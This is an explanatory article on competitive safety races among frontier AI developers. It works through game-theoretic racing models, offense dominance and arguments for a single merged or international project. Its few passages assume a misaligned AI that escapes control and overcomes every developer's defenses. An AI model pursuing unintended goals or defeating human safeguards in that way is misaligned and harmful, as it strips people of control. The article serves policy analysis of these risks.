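# Safety races among AI developers and the case for a single project

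## What is a safety race to the bottom, and why would it favor a single project?

A safety race to the bottom is a competition in which each developer lowers its safety effort because its rivals do, or because they might. In artificial intelligence (AI), the phrase refers to the contest among frontier labs, the companies and state programs that build the most capable AI systems of their time. Several labs aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's Charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019, Amanda Askell and colleagues described the race as a collective action problem in which all the labs would be better off if all cooperated, yet each believes that it gains by not cooperating (quoted in Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). One proposed remedy is to end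 the competition by handing the work to a single project, meaning one organization, national or international, that does all frontier AI development within its reach.

### Two labs and three months of tests

Suppose two labs, Lab A and Lab B, have each finished training a powerful model. Each can spend three more months testing it for dangerous flaws, or skip the tests and launch. The lab that launches first gains 100 units of profit and influence, and the other gains 20. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of launching first. If only one skips, it launches first nine times out of ten and is otherwise held up by unrelated delays. If either or both skip, there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster in which each lab would lose 200 units, an expected loss of 20 each. The first number in each cell is Lab A's expected payoff and the second is Lab B's.

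| | Lab B tests | Lab B skips |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A tests | 60, 60 | 8, 72 |
| Lab A skips | 72, 8 | 40, 40 |

If Lab B tests, Lab A gets 60 by testing and 72 by skipping. If Lab B skips, Lab A gets 8 by testing and 40 by skipping. Skipping is better for Lab A either way, and Lab B faces the same numbers, so both skip and get 40 each instead of the 60 each they would get if both tested. Both skipping is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither lab can gain by changing only its own choice. Both testing is not an equilibrium, because either lab could go from 60 to 72 by skipping. The labs end up here even though neither is careless and both know the odds exactly.

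The numbers are illustrative, but the structure follows *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND about two countries that choose between a baseline and an accelerated path to AGI. Whether the countries end up in this trap depends on the prize, which is what a developer gains by arriving first, such as profit, status or power. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. Here A and B are the payoffs of arriving first and second, x is the chance that a careful country beats an accelerating one, and c is the loss that both bear if either accelerates. In the example above, the condition holds because 0.4 × 80 = 32 and c is 20.

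If the expected loss rises to 40, a lab whose rival tests gets 60 by testing and only 52 by skipping, so both labs testing becomes a Nash equilibrium. Both labs skipping remains an equilibrium too, because a lab whose rival skips gets 20 by skipping and −12 by testing. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. A lab no longer has a reason to skip testing if its rival tests, but it lacks assurance that the rival will.

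Part of the trouble is an externality, meaning harm that one party's decision does to others. The lab that skips keeps all of the improvement in its own odds, while the other lab bears half of the expected damage. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls this the hazard externality and includes it in an economic model of three labs. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs get through this period in 18 months. Under a common rule, one limit on speed or risk that binds every developer, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the gap illustrates a mechanism and does not measure a real danger.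 In the model, labs hurry mostly because they want to beat each other, and less because part of the damage would fall on someone else. Removing the contest for the prize, while leaving the externality in place, closes more than nine tenths of the gap, or 69 percent of it if the starting risk is 25 percent.

It also matters who a disaster harms. A private disaster is an AI failure whose losses fall only on the developer that caused it, such as a faulty product that leads to lawsuits. A shared disaster harms every developer, whoever caused it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two competing firms facing a shared disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise treats a misaligned AGI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, as a catastrophe for both winner and loser.

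If the expected loss of 40 in the payoff table fell only on a lab that skips testing, each lab would test whatever the other did. Testing would yield 60, against 52 for skipping, if the rival tests, and 28 against 20 if the rival skips. A shared loss of the same size has no such effect, because a lab whose rival skips testing bears the loss whether or not it tests. In the RAND game, though, a large enough shared loss does make mutual caution stable, provided both sides expect it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also finds that a higher hazard favors pacing, which means developing more slowly than one could so that safety work can keep up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that the catastrophe cancels out of each player's comparison, so the players race however large it is, but that is too strong as a general claim.

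### The argument for a single project

If one owner buys both labs, the owner's payoff is the sum of the two numbers in each cell, which is 120 if both models go through the tests and 80 otherwise. The owner therefore has no reason to skip the tests. The argument for a single project generalizes from this example, and each of its steps can be questioned.

1. Safety costs time. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, imagines a method of controlling an AI that takes six months to design, build and test once the rest of the system works. In a close race, a team that does this work may simply hand its lead to a less careful one. Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, doubted early on that safety and capability trade off so neatly, since customers may reward safe products. How much of a lead a developer can buy by skimping is a central quantity in the original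 racing model.

2. Arriving first pays. Abraham and colleagues list influence over standards, access to new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage. Does the prize have to include the power to defeat everyone else, or is ordinary commercial success enough? That is the question of whether the race needs offense dominance, a condition in which attacking is easier or cheaper than defending.

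3. A disaster hurts more than its maker. With two equal labs, each bears half of the harm to the industry, and with ten it bears a tenth. This step leads to the question of how the number of competitors changes the danger.

4. So rivals take more risk than they would if they decided together. This is a prediction about behavior, and experiments, other industries and the record of AI labs can all count for or against it. The prediction also depends on whether rivals can see each other's progress, and on whether they slow down when one of them does.

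5. A lone developer would not take that extra risk, having nobody to beat and nobody to share the damage with. The arithmetic of the merged labs supports this only in part. Gan's coordinated labs, for instance, weigh their own losses and not those of the public, so even a sole developer could run risks that the public would refuse. Would a single project really remove the pressure to cut safety?

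6. So all frontier development should merge into one project. This does not follow from the other steps alone. If an enforceable contract obliged both labs to test, each would get 60, and the total would be the same 120 with no merger at all. Whoever argues for merging has to show that it is more achievable or more reliable than a common rule, and that its other costs are bearable. The strength of the whole argument turns on that comparison.

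### Forms of a single project

The simplest form of a single project is a merger, which puts the staff, chips and models of several labs under one owner. A merger ends the rivalry among those labs, but labs outside it are still racing.

A national project goes further, because a government combines all the frontier work in its country, or in a group of allied countries, into one body. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note, examines a US-led version. Such a project would probably reduce racing among Western developers. Its effect on the race with China is much harder to predict, because pooled computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution, or China might centralize in response and speed up too. The note tentatively argues against centralizing, mainly because doing so would concentrate power.

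Only an international project could remove the rivalry between states from the race, and only if the leading states joined. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that major governments could set up a project "that many current efforts become part of." Their alternative was to agree on a common rule limiting how fast frontier capability may grow each year. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a project with a monopoly on AGI development, modeled on Intelsat, the international consortium for communications satellites. It includes a draft treaty in plain English.

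### Early proposals to merge

The idea predates the present generation of AI companies. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model in which teams can get ahead by skimping on safety, and found that adding teams raises the danger in most situations. They advised that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to "encourage groups to merge." They also favored joint projects as a way to lower enmity, their measure of how much a team loses when another team succeeds. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) then discussed an international collaboration. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of the passage, Bostrom expected collaboration to bring more safety, slower progress and a fairer division of the benefits, and thought it best to begin before anyone knew who stood to gain most.

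OpenAI turned the idea into a promise in its 2018 Charter. The company wrote that it feared a late-stage race "without time for adequate safety precautions." If a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This timing fits the logic of the payoff table, since the promise would remove a competitor when AGI is closest. But the promise bound only OpenAI, left the details to case-by-case agreements, and didn't specify who would judge whether a rival was value-aligned. *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the clause among the arrangements meant to align OpenAI's incentives with a good outcome.

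*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) does not repeat the promise to step aside. Altman expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the commitment, although the Charter was still on OpenAI's website that June. Euronews also quoted a blog post in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wanted "no one to have the ring," which is close to the opposite of a single project.

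The leading labs have since tried cooperating as separate companies. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Later that month six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan notes, sets no limit on speed. Felstead lists other steps short of a merger, including joint testing, shared incident reports and agreed pauses, and warns that fear of antitrust law may deter labs from taking them.

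### The security argument

People also recommend a single project for security reasons unrelated to haste. They argue that dangerous AI must stay in one place because attackers would otherwise win. Bostrom's example of this offense dominance is a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to protect against. With many independent actors, someone would eventually release it, whether by accident, in a war or as blackmail. Having fewer actors with access improves the chance of avoiding a release.

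The racing argument does not depend on theft or sabotage. The two labs in the payoff table would skip their tests even if they were perfectly secure against both, and the harm would come from a flaw that three more months might have exposed. If ten patient labs all finished their tests, racing would no longer be a concern, but the security argument would still apply because someone could steal a dangerous model from any of the ten. Forethought accordingly treats theft separately from racing, and considers protection against theft more important the more AI enables offense-dominant technologies.

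The problems also need different remedies. A mandatory testing period would address haste but still leave many groups in control of powerful systems. Better security would protect the systems from theft, but a secure lab can still launch too early.

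## How does the original racing model reach its result?

Lab A and Lab B could only test or skip, and the risk of disaster was the same whether one of them skipped or both did. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues let any number of teams compete and let each decide how much safety to give up. They calculate the probability of a disaster from three inputs: the number of teams, the enmity between them, and how much skill matters compared with giving up safety. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford University, issued the paper as a technical report in October 2013, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016. Economists who model AI races still cite and extend it.

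### The rules of the race

The model has n teams, where n is at least two. Each team has a capability c, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes as how quickly the team's talent, money and other resources would let it build the AI if it took no precautions. Capability is partly luck, so c is a random number between 0 and µ (mu), with every value equally likely.

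Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety level matters for the outcome, because no other team launches an AI.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and both choose a safety level of 0.8. Their scores are 0.1 and −0.2, so the stronger team wins and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If the weaker team drops its safety level to 0.4, its score rises to 0.2, so it wins instead and the chance of disaster rises to 60 percent.

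A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At e = 0.4, losing to a rival is 40 percent as bad as a disaster, and at e = 1 it is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success. They also take enmity as given, so the model leaves open whether ordinary commercial rivalry is enough to produce it.

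The number µ sets how much skill matters. Giving up all safety adds at most 1 point to a team's score. The weakest possible team can therefore match the strongest by dropping every precaution when µ is 1, but doing so closes only a fifth of the gap when µ is 5.

No team wants to cut safety to zero, because an AI with s = 0 always causes a disaster and the winner gets nothing. *Superintelligence 28* makes the same point about Bostrom's account of the race, noting that someone about to take over a worthless world would often accept a lower chance of winning a more valuable one. Each team therefore has to balance its chance of winning against the value of what it wins. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium in three situations, which differ in what the teams know about capabilities.

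### When nobody knows any capability

In the first situation, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013. Organizations knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which route would lead to it.

Since all the teams are in the same position, they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. We can find s by considering what happens if one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε while the others keep theirs at s.

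The cut raises the team's score by ε, so the team now also wins the races in which its best rival was ahead by less than ε. The chance that the team's capability falls within ε below that rival's is ε/µ, wherever the rival's capability lies. The team's chance of winning therefore rises by ε/µ, however many rivals it has.

A winner expects a payoff of s and a loser expects (1 − e)s, so turning a loss into a win is worth se. The cut raises the chance of winning by ε/µ, so the gain from it is ε × se/µ.

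The downside comes from the races that the team would have won anyway, which are 1/n of the total. In those races, the probability that its AI works falls by ε, so its expected loss across all races is ε/n. Changes of order ε² are too small to matter.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost. Otherwise the team would want to cut further, or to restore some of its safety:

se/µ = 1/n, so **s = µ/(en)**.

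Safety can't exceed 1, so when µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero. When µ is smaller, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

The gain from cutting safety depends on the current safety level, s, but the added risk does not. As the teams cut safety, winning becomes less valuable, until a better chance of winning is no longer worth the extra risk. The race therefore stops at some positive level of safety.

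With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and µ = 1, the formula gives s = 0.5. If both teams kept complete safety (s = 1), each would win half the time and have an expected payoff of 0.5. But a team that cuts its safety to 0.9 while its rival stays at 1 wins 59.5 percent of the time, which raises its expected payoff to about 0.54. Its best reply to a fully safe rival is to cut to about 0.82. The rival's best reply to that is about 0.70, the next is about 0.62, and the replies continue down toward 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet effect. Once both teams are at 0.5, each has an expected payoff of only 0.25, half of what it would be if both stayed fully safe.

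More teams make this worse because each is less likely to win. With five teams, a team that cuts its safety risks a victory it had only a one-in-five chance of getting, while the cut still raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent.

### When each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its own capability can choose its safety level accordingly. Weak teams have to take more risk to compete with strong ones, which can take more precautions and still win. The equilibrium is therefore a rule, s(x), that gives the safety level of a team with capability x.

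Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable team still has a higher score after its precautions are deducted. Otherwise, the team would do better by destroying some of its own capability. The most capable team therefore always wins. A team with capability x wins if all n − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹.

Suppose again that this team lowers its safety by ε. How many more races does it win? Slightly stronger rivals also take slightly more precautions, so their scores rise more slowly than their capabilities. If s′(x) is the slope of the safety rule, scores rise by 1 − s′(x) for each unit of capability. The cut therefore lets the team overtake rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − s′(x)) above its own. The chance that its best rival lies in that narrow range is

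ε × (n − 1)xⁿ⁻² / [(1 − s′(x))µⁿ⁻¹].

Each of these extra wins is worth se, as before, because a rival that the team only just overtakes has almost the same capability and so almost the same safety level. The cost is ε times the original chance of winning, or ε(x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting gain equal to cost and canceling what they share leaves

s(x) × e(n − 1) / (1 − s′(x)) = x.

A straight line through zero solves this. If s(x) = kx, the slope is k, and the equation becomes ke(n − 1) = 1 − k. It follows that k = 1/(en − e + 1), and the rule is

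**s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)**,

again with a maximum of 1.

With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team sets its safety at half its capability. Only the strongest possible team reaches a safety of 0.5, the level every team chose when no team had any information, and all the others choose less. The better of two random capabilities averages two thirds, so the winner's safety averages one third and the chance of disaster is 67 percent.

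In general, the winner's capability averages nµ/(n + 1), so the probability of disaster is 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] as long as µ is below en − e + 1. Above that point, some teams are capable enough to choose complete safety, and the probability becomes (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ].

### When everyone knows every capability

If all capabilities are public, only the two strongest teams matter. Let Δ (delta) be the leader's margin, its capability minus that of the second team, and suppose the leader chooses safety level s. If the second team lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. To overtake the leader, it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so its expected payoff is also just below s − Δ.

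Overtaking isn't worthwhile if s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e)s, which is the same as saying that s is no greater than Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses

**s = Δ/e**,

or complete safety if its margin is at least e.

When e = 0.5 and the margin is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. Its rival's expected payoff from losing is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. To win, the rival would have to set its own safety level below 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff slightly below 0.2, so it has no reason to try.

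*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the second team's equilibrium safety level as (1 − e)Δ/e, which is 0.2 in this example. At that level, its score ties with the leader's, and the leader wins the tie under the solution. The second team takes half as many precautions as the leader, and it would win if the leader became any more careful.

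How capable the leader is doesn't matter here, only how far ahead it is. Two brilliant teams that are exactly level will both drop to zero safety, and a disaster is then certain. The margin between the best two of n teams averages µ/(n + 1), so extra teams tend to put someone close behind the leader. When µ is less than e, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)]. When µ is larger, some leads are big enough for complete safety, and the probability is

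1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ].

### Skill, numbers and knowledge

The table applies these formulas to six cases. The last three columns give the probability of disaster in equilibrium.

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Teams (n) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
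| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 21.9% |

Nobody has measured µ or e for real AI developers, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The comparisons between rows and columns are more useful than any single number.

Risk falls as µ, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, rises. With enmity at 0.5 and two teams that know only their own capability, raising µ from 1 to 5 reduces the risk from 56 to 3 percent. A team has little reason to give up safety if doing so hardly improves its position. When µ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought that the technology itself largely determines µ, so the best they could suggest was to steer research toward approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

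Enmity is easier to change. Halving it from 1 to 0.5, with µ at 1, lowers the risk in every column. Merging is one way to reduce enmity. Bova and colleagues use the same model to study another, the Windfall Clause, under which developers pledge to donate a large share of any extremely large profits. Suppose two firms with full enmity and µ = 1 each pledge half of the prize to causes they value at 60 percent of keeping the money. If the AI works, the winner gets 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and the loser gets 0.3 instead of nothing. The loser gets 0.5 less than the winner, and 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, so the firms behave as if enmity were 0.625. With public information, the risk of disaster falls from 67 to 49 percent, and each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.28, even though the winner gives away half of its prize.

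The firms in this example stay separate, so a race can become less fierce without a merger. But a pledge has to be credible. Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only if every competitor signs, though they acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

More teams usually mean more risk. With public information, going from two teams to five always raises the risk, and with no information it does so unless µ is high enough for everyone to choose complete safety. With private information, more teams can lower the risk. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3.0 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks when capabilities are private, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with five teams than with two. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer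 than two once µ passes about 3.8. In a later model, presented in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a critical number of firms above which firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them.

In this model, ignorance is never more dangerous than either kind of information. A team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak has to choose one safety level for both possibilities. Once it learns that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, it has a reason to gamble on less safety. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning harm that comes from true information.

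Public information can be either safer or more dangerous than private information. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 1, public information is safer, with a 42 percent risk of disaster compared with 56 percent under private information. In a quarter of these races, the leader is ahead by at least 0.5 and can see that it would still win with complete safety. Under private information, even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only 0.67, because it can't rule out a rival close behind.

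For these two teams, private information becomes safer than public information once µ passes about 1.7. Private information is dangerous only when every team is weak, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ, where n is the number of teams. Public information is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close, and the chance of that shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ. Doubling µ from 5 to 10 cuts the risk from 3.0 to 0.75 percent under private information, but only from 9.7 to 4.9 percent under public information.

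Armstrong and colleagues would encourage teams to share information when both enmity and µ are low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. Developers who can test their own models probably can't remain completely ignorant of their capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that whether private or public information is safer also depends on how likely a small lead is to win the race.

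### What the model leaves out

Each team makes a single choice, at the same time as all the others. Real developers make decisions about safety over years and can change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, note that questions of observability and dynamic coordination don't arise in a static race like this one. The ratchet is a story about how teams might reach the equilibrium, and it isn't part of the formal model, which solves for the equilibrium directly.

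For the same reason, no team can react to what another does. Public information in the model tells teams how capable their rivals are, but it doesn't let them see a rival slow down and slow down in return. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can watch each other and stop. When the danger is high compared with the profit from going further, each prefers to stop if and only if the other does. The 2013 model doesn't include this kind of conditional restraint, so its equilibrium can't show that such restraint would fail.

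The original model also leaves out learning, since teams know from the start how much risk remains at each safety level and learn nothing by waiting. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to minimize its dangers. If the rivals are only moderately adversarial, or if the trailing state is not very capable, that state uses the risky technology only if it catches up. A delay can therefore make the technology itself safer, a benefit that *Racing to the Precipice* does not include.

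Armstrong and colleagues also assume that each added unit of safety reduces a team's speed by exactly one unit. But Miles Brundage, in his comments for *Superintelligence 28*, suggested that safety and capability could reinforce each other if the field turned to AI that works with people often and over long periods. Teams would adopt precautions that also improved capability, however intense the race. The model's trade-off would then apply only to the remaining precautions, such as a long final round of tests, and the equilibrium formulas would overstate the total danger.

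In the original model, the only drawback of safety precautions is that they slow a developer down. They require no extra money, staff or computing power. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models a race over many rounds of development, in which developers who follow safety procedures both move more slowly and pay a cost that the others avoid. This difference matters for a single project, which would have no rivals to outrun but might still skip precautions to save money.

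Every disaster in the model harms all the teams, never just one. It need not be human extinction. Bova and colleagues point out that the payoffs would also fit an accident that led to a complete ban on the technology, since a ban would hurt all the firms equally.

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, so even a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead model a contest between two states in which a higher score only improves the odds of winning. When luck matters a great deal, cutting safety does little to improve a state's chances, and both states choose the highest level of safety. The researchers conclude that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead is more decisive, so the original assumption is pessimistic.

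The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster is optimistic, because technology races often involve risky tests by several competitors. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore also consider a case in which both the winner's and the loser's precautions affect the overall risk. When neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, both choose less safety than they would if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless they were already well inside the range where complete safety is the best choice. They do so because each state's precautions now protect against only part of the danger but slow that state down just as much.

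## Does the race need offense dominance?

Armstrong and colleagues describe teams that cut safety to build AI first and cannot attack one another. A safety race to the bottom can therefore begin without offense dominance. The balance between offense and defense still affects how dangerous the race becomes, because a developer's defenses affect how much it loses when a rival succeeds or fails.

### Where attack and defense could matter

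The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the offense-defense balance as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders. When the balance shifts toward defense, harms become less likely and less severe. The term is loose, and according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), it can refer to how inclined actors are to attack, how much damage attacks do, or how vulnerable a target is. In a race between AI developers, the balance could affect how much the winner gains, how much a developer loses if a rival succeeds, and how far a disaster spreads beyond the developer that caused it.

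Suppose five developers each own a business worth 100, and the first to build a working AGI wins a prize worth another 100. If attacking is easy, the winner might also seize its rivals' businesses or dictate terms to governments, which would make the prize far larger.

The loss from a rival's success depends on what the losers have left. If each loser keeps its old business, worth 100, enmity is 0.5, because 100 is halfway between the winner's 200 and the zero that everyone would have after a shared disaster. If the winner can take everything from the losers, enmity is 1. If the losers keep their businesses and also get a share of the new market, leaving each with 150, enmity is 0.25. The prize and the loss can change independently. A growing market can make winning more valuable without taking anything from the losers, and an attack can ruin a loser without enriching the winner.

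A developer's failed AI may destroy all five businesses, leaving everyone with nothing. But if the other four developers can protect themselves, it destroys only one business, and each of the four keeps its 100.

### Racing without attacks

The AI race models in this table differ in what developers choose and what they compete for, but none lets one developer attack another.

| Model | What a developer chooses | What the leader gains | What a disaster destroys |
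|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Its level of safety | The value of building the first AI | Every team's payoff |
| Gan | How much computing power to use for research | A commercial prize | Every lab's stake |
| Fudenberg and Koh | When to stop developing | Higher profits | Both firms' profits |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | How fast to develop | Higher profits | Both firms' profits |
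| *To regulate or not* | Whether to follow safety procedures | Market income and a final prize | The unsafe developer's payoff |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | When to deploy | Most or all of the value of AGI | Both players' welfare |

Ordinary commerce can create a large gap between winning and losing. Gan assumes a prize worth three times the rest of a lab's business, so the winner gets four times as much as a loser, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.75. Prestige would also create a gap, since two teams that both want to be remembered as the inventors of AGI have a reason to skip tests even if neither expects to earn or conquer anything. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a loser gets 1 − W if the winner's AI is safe, where W is the winner's advantage, whatever its source.

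Military power could raise the stakes further, especially between states, but perhaps by less than people expect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a decisive strategic advantage requires someone to stay in control of the leading AI systems. Racing makes a loss of control more likely, so it also makes this advantage harder to gain.

The ability to attack might even slow a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites proposals in which the United States and China keep each other cooperating by threatening to sabotage data centers. Such threats work only if the attacks would succeed. *Against racing to AGI* notes that developers might use AI to secure their systems against cyberattacks, and that nobody yet knows whether AI will favor attackers or defenders. Stronger defenses could therefore make a race less dangerous but also remove one restraint on it.

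### The assumption inside a shared disaster

The racing argument may still rely on offense dominance without mentioning it. In most of these models, one developer's failed AI ruins everybody. To do that, a misaligned AI would have to overcome everybody's defenses, including any AI systems that other developers and governments use to protect themselves. Taking it for granted that the AI would manage this means assuming that attack beats defense.

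*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives reasons to think that attack often has the advantage over defense. An engineered pathogen, like the one in Bostrom's example, can spread long before anyone develops a cure. An attacker on a power grid needs only one overlooked weakness, while the defenders have to find and repair them all. If advanced AI gives attackers advantages like these, a shared disaster is a reasonable assumption. But the support for that assumption comes from biology and computer security, not from the existence of competition.

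Some harms can spread to every developer without offense dominance. The disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model is a market collapse that ends both firms' profits. They mainly interpret it as the extinction of the industry, but the same equations would fit a simpler collapse, such as customers abandoning every company's AI after one company's accident. A public backlash could also end both firms' profits if it led to the ban that Bova and colleagues mention, because good cybersecurity doesn't protect a careful developer from a new law.

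This reply preserves the logic of the race but weakens the case for a single project. A ban or a collapse in sales would be terrible for developers but might be tolerable for everyone else. If those were the worst outcomes, a single project would mostly protect the industry's profits. The argument that racing endangers humanity still depends on the possibility of disasters that other people cannot contain.

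### What changes if disasters stay local

An extension of the 2013 model, which Armstrong and colleagues did not make, gives a rough estimate of how much strong defenses would calm the race. It uses the no-information case, in which all n teams choose the same safety level s. In the original model, a team gets nothing if a rival's AI fails. In the extension, such a bystander keeps δ, on a scale where winning with a working AI is worth 1. A developer whose own AI fails still gets nothing.

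As before, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, where µ is the importance of skill. A winner expects s. A loser now expects (1 − e)s + δ(1 − s), because it keeps something when the rival's AI fails. Turning a loss into a win is therefore worth se − δ(1 − s), compared with se in the original model. The added risk still costs the team ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

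[se − δ(1 − s)]/µ = 1/n, so **s = (µ/n + δ)/(e + δ)**,

with a maximum of 1. When δ is 0, this is the original formula.

The table applies the extension to the five developers, with µ = 1. A δ of 0.5 means bystanders keep their old businesses, worth 100. The last column compares the race with the case where all five choose complete safety.

| Enmity (e) | Bystander keeps (δ) | Safety level | Chance that the winner's AI fails | Average gain per developer from ending the race |
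|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 60% | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 30% | 12 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 7% | 5 |

When disasters are local and enmity is 0.5, a loser has 100 whether the winner's AI works or fails. Each developer therefore has less reason to take risks to stop a rival from winning, and safety rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The race continues because all five developers still want the extra 100. If good defenses also let losers share in the new market, enmity halves and safety reaches 0.93.

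Keeping disasters local cannot end this race by itself. Even if δ were 1, so that a rival's failure left a bystander as well off as if it had won, safety would reach only 0.8 with enmity at 0.5. Every team chooses complete safety only when enmity is no greater than µ/n, which is 0.2 here, whatever the value of δ. If defenses can contain accidents but not a victorious rival, so that enmity is 1 and δ is 0.5, safety is only 0.47.

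Defense makes developers more careful only if they still bear the losses from their own mistakes. Suppose that a failed developer, instead of losing everything, keeps its old business too, because of strong defenses or bankruptcy law. With enmity at 0.5, the gain from a small cut in safety is then the same as in the original model, but the developer's expected loss from that cut is only half as large. Safety falls to 0.2, lower than when disasters were shared, so failures are more common, though each does less damage.

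### A race in which only the careless pay

The Anh Han and colleagues model private disasters directly in *To regulate or not*. Two developers compete over W rounds of work. In each round, a developer either follows safety procedures, which cost c, or ignores them and works v times as fast. The developers divide a market income of b in each round according to their speed. Whoever finishes first wins a much larger prize, B, which they split if they finish together.

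A developer that cuts corners on safety faces two risks. If others discover the unsafe work, the developer loses its income for that round. It may also suffer a setback that destroys everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is p if the developer ignores safety throughout, and proportionally lower if it does so only some of the time. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a later version of the game in which only the developer that finishes ahead can suffer the setback.

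In one of their examples, B is 10,000, W is 100, v is 1.5 and p is 0.6. The table shows what a developer earns from the prize, averaged over the rounds it takes to finish. It leaves out market income and the cost of safety, which are small by comparison.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 60 | 30 |

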